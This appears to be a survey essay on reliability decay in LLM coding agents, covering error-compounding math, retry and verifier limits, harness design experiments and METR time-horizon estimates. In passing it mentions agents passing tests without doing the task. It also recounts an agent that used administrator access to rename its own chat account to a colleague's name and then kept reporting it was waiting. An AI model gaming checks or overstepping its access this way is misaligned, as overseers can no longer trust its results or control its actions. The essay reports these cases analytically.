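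LeCun acknowledged that the formula assumes errors are independent. In an interview the same month, he called this "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). When he showed the formula again in September 2025, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors" (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. If so, then with an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of about 70 tokens has an even chance of being correct. With a rate of 0.1%, the length is about 700 tokens. An agent can easily output 20,000 tokens in a run. If half of such runs succeed, the formula implies one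 fatal error in about 29,000 tokens. Either the models are already that accurate, or many of their errors aren't fatal. For code, the second is at least partly true, since the agent can correct a misspelt variable name a moment later.

### Unequal steps

Dropping the assumption that all steps are equally reliable changes little by itself. Suppose 90 of 100 steps cannot fail and each of the other ten succeeds 90% of the time. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the whole run succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, slightly less than with equally reliable steps. Unequal reliability helps only if the number of risky steps grows more slowly than the total number of steps.

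Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that this is the case. They divide the *n* tokens of an output into *k* key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, and the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. If the error rates are *a* for key tokens and *b* for the others, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *a*)ᵏ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

One measurement found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If each of these key tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the error rate for other tokens is close to zero, a 1,000-token output with 90 key tokens has a 40% chance of being correct. If every token had a 1% chance of being wrong, the output would have a 0.004% chance of being correct.

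That is a big improvement, but the decay is still exponential as long as *k* remains 9% of *n*. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore suppose that *k* grows only like the logarithm or the square root of *n*, or that it stops growing, in which case reliability stops falling once the key decisions are made. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and both error rates together on one benchmark. For a coding agent, the idea is plausible within a single bug fix, where the diagnosis matters much more than another file listing. It is less plausible for a whole project, because larger programs usually require more decisions.

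### Repair

LeCun's formula also leaves no room for second chances, whereas the agent loop exists largely to provide them. Suppose the agent catches and repairs each error with probability *r*. A step then ruins the task only if an error occurs and the repair fails, so the chance of getting through a step is

1 − *e*(1 − *r*)

With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.9, the chance that a step leaves no unrepaired error is 0.999, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% without repair to 90%. With *r* = 0.5 it is 61%. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in one set of desktop tasks. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. The chance of success still falls as tasks get longer, only more slowly, and at 1,000 steps the agent with *r* = 0.9 is back to 37%.

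The curve changes shape if later steps can repair errors left by earlier ones. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Each step takes an on-track run off track with probability *e* and brings an off-track run back with probability *r*. Over time, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, that is 91%, whether the run has lasted 100 steps or 10,000. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems behave like this, but reports no results.

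However, an agent's run has to end at some point, and anything still broken then stays broken. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) accounts for this by treating a run as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The run ends in either success or fatal failure, and reliability is the chance that it ends in success. Suppose an agent with a bug in its code has a 20% chance at each step of finding and fixing it, and a 5% chance of declaring the job finished. It will fix four out of five such bugs. A harness that keeps the agent running while tests are failing improves these odds without changing the model.

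Trying to repair answers can also make correct ones wrong. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's answers to 1,319 questions as wrong, and 473 of those were wrong. Retrying fixed only 58 of the 473 and spoiled 50 of the 67 correct answers that had been flagged by mistake, for a net gain of eight. At those rates, retrying helps only if more than about 86% of the flags are correct. The model was weak, with about 28% of its first answers correct, and a coding agent can restore an earlier version of a file. But an agent that rewrites working code because of an unreliable test still risks breaking it.

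### Retrying until a check accepts

An outer loop can also discard a failed attempt and start again, and keep doing so until a check accepts the result. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability *q*, and that the check passes every right result but also passes wrong ones at a rate *f*. Take *q* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1. Of 100 attempts, 30 are right and pass. Of the 70 wrong ones, 7 pass. So 30 of the 37 accepted results are right, or 81%. In general, the share of accepted results that are right is

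*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If the check passes half of all wrong results, so that *f* = 0.5, the share falls to 46%.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for a limited number of attempts, *m*, that shows where it does matter. If *s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*f* is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt, the chance of ending up with a right result is

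(*q*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ)

The second factor is the chance that the check accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as *m* grows. The first factor is a ceiling. With *q* = 0.3, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Maximum attempts | Perfect check (*f* = 0) | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 61% | 44% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 46% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% | 46% |

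So after a few attempts, the check limits reliability, and further attempts add almost nothing. A team making three attempts with the weaker check would gain two percentage points by making ten instead, and 36 points in total if it also switched to a check that passes only a tenth of wrong results. A better model also raises the ceiling, because it raises *q*. The ceiling can be very low, as it was for GenProg, where most patches that passed the tests were wrong.

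Checks can also reject good work. This does little harm when there is another attempt to use, but a lot when there isn't. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, where a language model judged a coding agent's patches. With one attempt per issue, filtering patches through this judge reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The ceiling is lowest on hard tasks. If *q* is 0.03 instead of 0.3, only 24% of the results accepted by a check with *f* = 0.1 are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the effect on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems used to test the 2021 Codex. They drew 200 solutions per problem, used the original tests as the check, and judged the accepted programs with a much larger test suite. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts.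 Each attempt is a fresh draw, but the easy problems drop out after a few attempts, leaving the hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues then weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one. For the four models they compared, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computing were free. Those models are old and the problems were short, so that limit won't carry over to current agents. The selection effect should carry over wherever tasks differ in difficulty. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same effect in mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed and found more false ones among those that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

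The value of *f* also depends on which model is being checked. Iyengar calculated that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more often right, because it wrote many more correct programs. But a team that switches to a better model can't assume that its old tests will catch the same share of wrong programs.

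The formula fits the agent loop only roughly, because it assumes each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. An agent that reads the failure message is more likely to get the next attempt right, so *q* rises. But if the agent can read the tests, it can write code that passes them without doing the task, so *f* may rise too.

### Errors with a shared cause

Retrying works best when failures are random. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that errors in separate calls are independent because each call uses a different random seed. A seed affects which tokens the model picks, but not what it learned in training or the text it was given, so a mistake caused by either of those is likely to happen again.

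In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten tries produced at least one right answer for 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Using a second model helped less than one might expect, since it tended to fail on the same problems. Coding agents show the same pattern. All 175 systems that had submitted results to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues.

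If the model can never solve a task and the check sometimes accepts wrong attempts, retrying does harm, because each retry is another chance for a wrong result to pass. With *f* = 0.1, the chance that the check accepts at least one of ten wrong attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An agent that stopped after the first rejected attempt would have correctly reported failure.

Different checks can also miss the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Asking for nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on MATH-500, but it raised success by one to five percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Extra judges can therefore help where their mistakes differ.

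A false belief can have the same effect within a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if it had asked the right person. Counting these turns as 81 separate failures would be misleading because they all came from one mistake, and more turns gave the agent no better chance of success.

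Restarting with an empty history, as Huntley's Ralph loop does, would remove a mistaken belief like this if it existed only in the conversation. Restarting doesn't help if the mistake is in a file that every run reads, like the contradictory keyword in Huntley's specifications.

### Departures in both directions

The correlation that makes retries less useful can also make long tasks more likely to succeed than *p*ⁿ predicts. Suppose a model never fails a step in half of all projects and fails 2% of steps in the other half. It succeeds at 99% of steps on average, so the formula predicts that it will complete 37% of 100-step tasks. But it completes all of them in the first half of projects and 13% in the second, or 57% overall.

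*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with results from 19 models. Agents had to work with simulated online services, for instance by renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each subtask was tested both alone and as part of a chain of up to 20. Models passed 93% of the single subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding a few groups of chains that no model ever passed. Multiplying the pass rates of the individual subtasks predicted a chain pass rate 33 points lower.

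Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's design. Only some subtasks depended on earlier ones, and grading covered only the last subtask and the earlier ones it relied on. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains typically took 14 calls, so the prediction included risks that the agents could avoid. Failures were also concentrated at the final step. In 77% of failed runs, the agent put the simulated service into the right state but then delivered the final answer incorrectly.

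Other evidence suggests long runs can succeed less often than *p*ⁿ. A model's earlier mistakes remain in the history it receives, and may make further mistakes more likely. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that SWE-agent's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one failed edit. Some of that drop must be a selection effect, since difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to put errors into the history deliberately.

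*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests a different mechanism. It argues that success falls faster than a constant risk per step would predict because agents can rarely detect and undo an early error. But *p*ⁿ already assumes that agents never recover from an error, so success can fall faster than *p*ⁿ only if the risk rises at later steps.

After surveying 1,547 papers in the summer of 2026, Chen and colleagues concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline to compare results with. They don't think reliability simply falls more slowly than this baseline predicts. In Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business over millions of tokens, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection to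 the context window filling up. An average risk per step describes such results poorly, since most runs are better than the average suggests and a few are much worse. Researchers have since fitted half-life and hazard-rate models to measured success rates, but Chen and colleagues found no theory that reliably predicts what sets off a breakdown.

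## Controlled experiments: longer tasks and different harnesses

Longer programming tasks are usually harder too, so a lower success rate on them doesn't show that length is the cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that was long but otherwise very easy. They gave the models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

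### Errors that breed errors

All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a steady error rate of 1% per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

The error rate rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each update against the model's own previous total, so a mistake on turn 5 did not make a correct update on turn 6 count as wrong, and the rise wasn't just old mistakes carried forward. The rise could have come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

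With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and mistakes in the history make further mistakes more likely.

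The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models add up far more words in one reply. Large models that answered directly could add up at most six words with 80% accuracy, while with reasoning GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

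Most coding agents today run on reasoning models, so they may avoid the plain form of self-conditioning. That isn't certain, because a coding agent often needs to look back at its earlier work, whereas a model does better on the adding task if it ignores everything except the last total.

### What a failed attempt does to the next one

A coding agent's history also contains error messages, and small models can become more likely, rather than less, to repeat an action after the history records its failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. For each test case, it compared how likely a model was to write a certain faulty tool call before trying it and after the history recorded its failure. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The effect was about as strong when the models repaired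 Python programs and received real error messages.

Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The main cause was therefore the text of the failed call, which the models tended to copy. Telling a model not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition more common, because the model then received the same input that had produced the mistake.

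That last result casts doubt on the common advice to clear the history before a retry. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives that advice after fitting a model to SWE-bench Verified results. If retries were independent, 98.6% of tasks should have succeeded within three attempts, but only 81.2% did. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context, and estimates that they multiply the error rate per step by 7.1. However, differences in task difficulty would produce such a gap even if every attempt began with an empty history.

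*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested the advice directly on coding tasks, with a small sample of 20 attempts per condition. A fresh context changed how the runs failed but didn't make more of them succeed, and it cost more. Huntley's Ralph loop restarts with an empty history, but the files have usually changed since the last run, so the model rarely gets the same input twice.

The way a harness presents an error can also affect whether the model recovers from it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the failed exchange but started a new user turn after it. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. They measured no gain on another benchmark, which included errors that produced no message.

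A history that includes a mistake and its repair may even help. In *When to Intervene?*, agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type.

### Why some tasks decay faster

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared how quickly success declines on different kinds of task, across nine models and 10,664 trajectories. In the "ledger" tasks, the model kept several account balances up to date and then reported one of them. In "refchain", it followed one variable through a series of assignments, most of them irrelevant. In "cipher", it applied a series of edits to a short string. In "toolqa", it followed a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool call at each node to find the next.

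For each pairing of model and task, Mittal compared three curves and found that a geometric one fitted best in 28 cases out of 36:

P(success) = *r*ᴴ

Here *H* is the number of steps and *r* is the reliability of one step, so this is the previous section's *p*ⁿ fitted to data. In most of the other cases, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

Among the three tasks that didn't use tools, performance declined fastest on cipher for every model and generally slowest on refchain. Much of this is due to how the tasks are structured. One wrong edit in cipher spoils the string for every later edit, whereas a wrong balance in ledger does no harm if nobody asks for that account. Two tasks of the same length can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how many steps the final answer relies on. Similarly, in software, a mistake in a function that the whole program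 calls can do far more damage than one in a rarely used report.

The toolqa results are the closest to a coding agent's work, and the geometric law fits them poorly. These are the success rates of four of the models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
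| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had a constant reliability per step, its 13% completion rate at 16 steps would imply *r* = 0.88, and it would have completed only 60% of the four-step chains and 36% of the eight-step ones. It did much better on both, then dropped sharply at 16 steps. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. The models are also old, and current agents routinely work for far more than 16 steps.

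Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This looks like the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues found, but part of the drop may come from earlier mistakes carried forward. A balance that is wrong at step 5 will normally still be wrong at step 15, even if the model does every later sum correctly. The paper's forecasts for real benchmarks are less useful. They give an average *r* of 0.61 and project 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

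The two studies disagree about shortening the history. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns. In Mittal's tests, success declined faster when the history was shortened. Sinha's adding task needs nothing from the past except the latest total, so removing older turns removes errors without losing anything the model needs. According to Mittal, trimming the history in the other tests also removed earlier reasoning that the models still needed. For a coding agent, the value of trimming will depend on what the harness removes, since a stale file listing is safer to lose than the reason for a design decision.

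### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* tests the extreme case of removing history. Its task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

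The system, called MAKER, uses a separate series of model calls for every move:

1. The harness sends the model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It leaves out the rest of the history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
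4. It repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), an answer that wins by *k* votes is right with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

A small increase in *k* greatly improves the chance of a perfect solution. With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution. Raising *k* to 4 increases that chance to 99%. GPT-4.1-mini, the model in the experiment, made roughly one error per thousand replies, so a margin of three was enough, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

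The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the cost by about 2,000, only twice the increase in the number of steps. This depends on taking one step per call. If each reply had to contain 1,000 moves, at 99% accuracy per move, the model would almost never produce two correct replies to count as matching votes, and the cost would be more than ten thousand times higher.

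Voting also requires errors to be largely independent, which the previous section showed is often not the case. In this experiment, the errors were mostly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Discarding long and misformatted replies barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the adding task, by contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly, perhaps because every vote was based on the same flawed history.

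Software development lacks most of what made this possible. MAKER's prompt contained the strategy, so it didn't have to work out the steps. Each move had one right answer, so the harness could count votes by checking whether replies were identical, but two correct fixes for the same bug will rarely match character for character. The full state of the puzzle fits in a line or two, while the part of a large program that matters to a change may be spread over dozens of files, which the agent has to find.

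The paper separates execution from "insights", meaning creating plans and ideas, and leaves open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) gives some reason to think there are, since it found that dividing work among several agents had little advantage over using a single agent when the parts of a task were tightly coupled. Much of software design consists of making parts less coupled, and once someone has done that, the remaining steps may be easy anyway.

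### What each part of a harness contributes

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, whereas the experiments above varied the task or the history. They kept the agent loop fixed and changed three parts around it: whether the model had to maintain a written plan, whether it had special tools for reading, searching and editing files or only a shell, and how the harness shortened the history. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, for a total of 176 combinations.

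Shortening the history mattered most when the context window was small. With a window of 32,000 tokens, it raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 percentage points, because 78.7% of runs without it overflowed the window and ended. The largest Nemotron model went from 6.4% without shortening to at least 51.4% with it. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the average gain was 2.7 points.

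The choice of method made little difference to success. Blanking out old tool results first and summarising only when necessary was usually cheapest. Fan and colleagues also tried a tool that let the model retrieve the blanked-out results. It didn't improve accuracy, and in more than half of the settings that offered it, no model called it.

The effects of plans and tools depended on the model. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified with the largest window, with the average cost per task in brackets:

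| Model | Plan and file tools | No plan | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Without the plan, 68.6% of the smallest model's runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 27.8% with the plan. The two strongest models solved about as many issues with or without the plan, but the plan cut their cost by roughly 30%, mainly because they spent fewer steps checking their work after an edit.

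Given only a shell, the smallest model often called tools that didn't exist. The largest Nemotron solved slightly more issues than before at less than half the cost, since it could combine several operations in one command. The effect depended on the task as well as the model's strength. Without the file tools, Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained nearly seven on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in the shell anyway. Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance.

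Comparisons of complete harnesses are consistent with this. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models and found no harness that was consistently best. Averaged over the models, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent scored within two points of each other. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of at most eight points among three harnesses, but a fortyfold difference in tokens used per solved task.

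Success rates do differ widely between harnesses when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited the agent to a window of about 20,000 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. Shortening old tool results and responding to repeated or stalled work raised the number of solved issues from 43 to 72 out of 169. A better harness therefore mostly saves money when a strong model has ample context, but it can determine whether the agent finishes at all when the model is weak or the context is limited.

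### Who decides the next step

In the basic agent loop, the model chooses each action and when to stop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) found that even a small research prototype uses the same design as the commercial products.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, think it is a basic mistake to put the model in charge of the loop. Their example is a program that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model running the loop may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, and a better model will still make these errors, though less often. A three-line `for` loop visits all eight pages every time. They propose that ordinary code handle all looping, branching and stopping, and call the model only for work that needs judgement, such as writing a summary.

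This would also keep the history short. When a function finishes, the function that called it keeps only a summary of the result, so the length of the input to each model call depends on how deeply the functions are nested, not on how many steps came before. These summaries could lose important details, as compaction does.

Their main evidence is an agent that operates a desktop computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded 86.8% of the time within 15 steps on three groups of tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The same model had scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps, and the best other system had scored 80.4%. That is a big improvement, but the agents differed in more than whether the model controlled the loop, and Qi and colleagues did not test their own agent with the model controlling it. These also were not programming tasks.

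Narasimhan's comparison of a fixed form with a tool loop, described in the previous section, is closer to a controlled test. The loop did worse and used about eight times as many tokens. The tasks were 20 well-defined queries about code, though, and Narasimhan limits the conclusion to areas with that much formal structure. Repairing whole programs is less regular, but Fan and colleagues cite earlier systems such as Agentless, which did well at it by following fixed steps to find the fault, repair it and validate the patch.

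Code is clearly better at enforcing a procedure. Compaction tends to drop rules such as "run the tests before every commit". *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a harness that puts such rules in a program. The harness makes the agent write a failing test, then write the code, then tidy up, and it stops for human approval at set points. Compaction can't erase this sequence because it was never in the model's context.

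However, a step that is guaranteed to run can still fail. The `for` loop will visit all eight pages, but any of the eight summaries may be wrong, and those errors compound as before. Many programming tasks also have no fixed sequence to write down. In the TypeError example, reading main.py might show that the real fault is in another file, and nobody could have listed the right files in advance. Qi and colleagues allow the program to query the model for the next stage and branch on the answer. This limits the options, but the model still chooses among them. They also accept that a model-driven loop may be better suited to open-ended exploration.

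The harness experiments suggest that models need less help from the harness as they improve. The written plan and special tools nearly doubled or more than doubled the smallest Nemotron's success rate, while the largest did best with only a shell. The harness in that study still enforced some rules that can be written without knowing how to solve the task. It blocked edits to files the model had not read, checked Python files for errors after edits made with its file tools, and ended a run after eight identical failing calls.

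The choice also affects what developers write. Qi and colleagues built each of their agents around a main loop of roughly 150 lines of Python. This is still ordinary programming, because the developers wrote the algorithm and used model calls in place of some functions. A developer who lets the model choose the sequence of steps writes the goal and the checks instead, and has to judge from the results whether the sequence was a good one.

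## Time-horizon measurements: how success falls with task length

In the experiments above, researchers could lengthen a task by adding words to a sum or disks to a puzzle. Ordinary programming tasks can't be adjusted this way, and counting steps doesn't measure their length well, because one agent may fix a bug in five tool calls and another in fifty. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses this measure to define a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

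### How METR builds a horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure behind the figures METR published up to May 2026:

1. METR wrote 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering, each with instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead.
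3. Each AI agent attempted the same tasks several times without human help, and the scoring program marked every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each agent, METR fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time.
5. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which that curve crosses 50% and 80%.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks would take a person, not how long the agent works. An agent with a one-week horizon may finish a week's worth of human work much sooner.

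The curve in step 4 is a logistic one, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Solving for 80% gives *t* = *h*/4^(1/β), so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real curves are often flatter. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted METR's public data and got a 50% horizon of 664 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, with β at about 0.61. The model's 80% horizon is therefore little more than an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

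The 80% horizon is calculated from *h* and β, which fix the whole curve, rather than measured separately. As METR (2026) points out in a January note, this means a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Extra successes at the long end flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner.

### From four minutes to a working week

METR's current figures date from 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a new version of the suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a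 year.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The longest horizon reached the upper end of that forecast a month before the year ended, though on a different set of tasks.

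A progress report from METR (2026) described its task suite as almost saturated by February, so METR needed new tasks. When an agent solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The new version adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A proposed explanation is that training by trial and error works best when a program can mark the answer at once, as in coding and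 mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

### The constant-hazard reading

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the original paper, suggested that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a formula the same year. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human time, is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. Then

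P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is the *p*ⁿ model from the theory section, with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. The 50% horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive element. The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by *h*, so it falls to 25% at twice the horizon and 12.5% at three times.

One measured horizon is then enough to calculate the horizon for any other success rate. For 80% success, the ratio of task length to the 50% horizon, *t*/*h*, must be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours. For 99% success the ratio is 0.0145, so the same agent would reach that rate only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

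### Hamilton's refit

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for lifetimes when the risk of death or breakdown changes with age. It adds one parameter, κ:

P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ = 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rises as the task goes on if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For the people METR had timed, it was about 0.37.

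On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds 25% of the time if the hazard is constant. With κ = 0.6, it succeeds 35% of the time, because 2^0.6 is 1.52 and 0.5^1.52 is 0.35. The next table extends the comparison to an agent with a 40-hour horizon and adds METR's type of curve with β = 0.8, which has almost the same slope at 40 hours as the Weibull curve.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic in log time, β = 0.8 |
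|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success on 80-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on 160-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |

Between 20 and 80 hours, the last two columns are nearly identical, and METR's data can't distinguish between them. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The curves differ at high reliability, but Hamilton estimated that telling them apart there would require running more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks so easy that agents almost never fail them.

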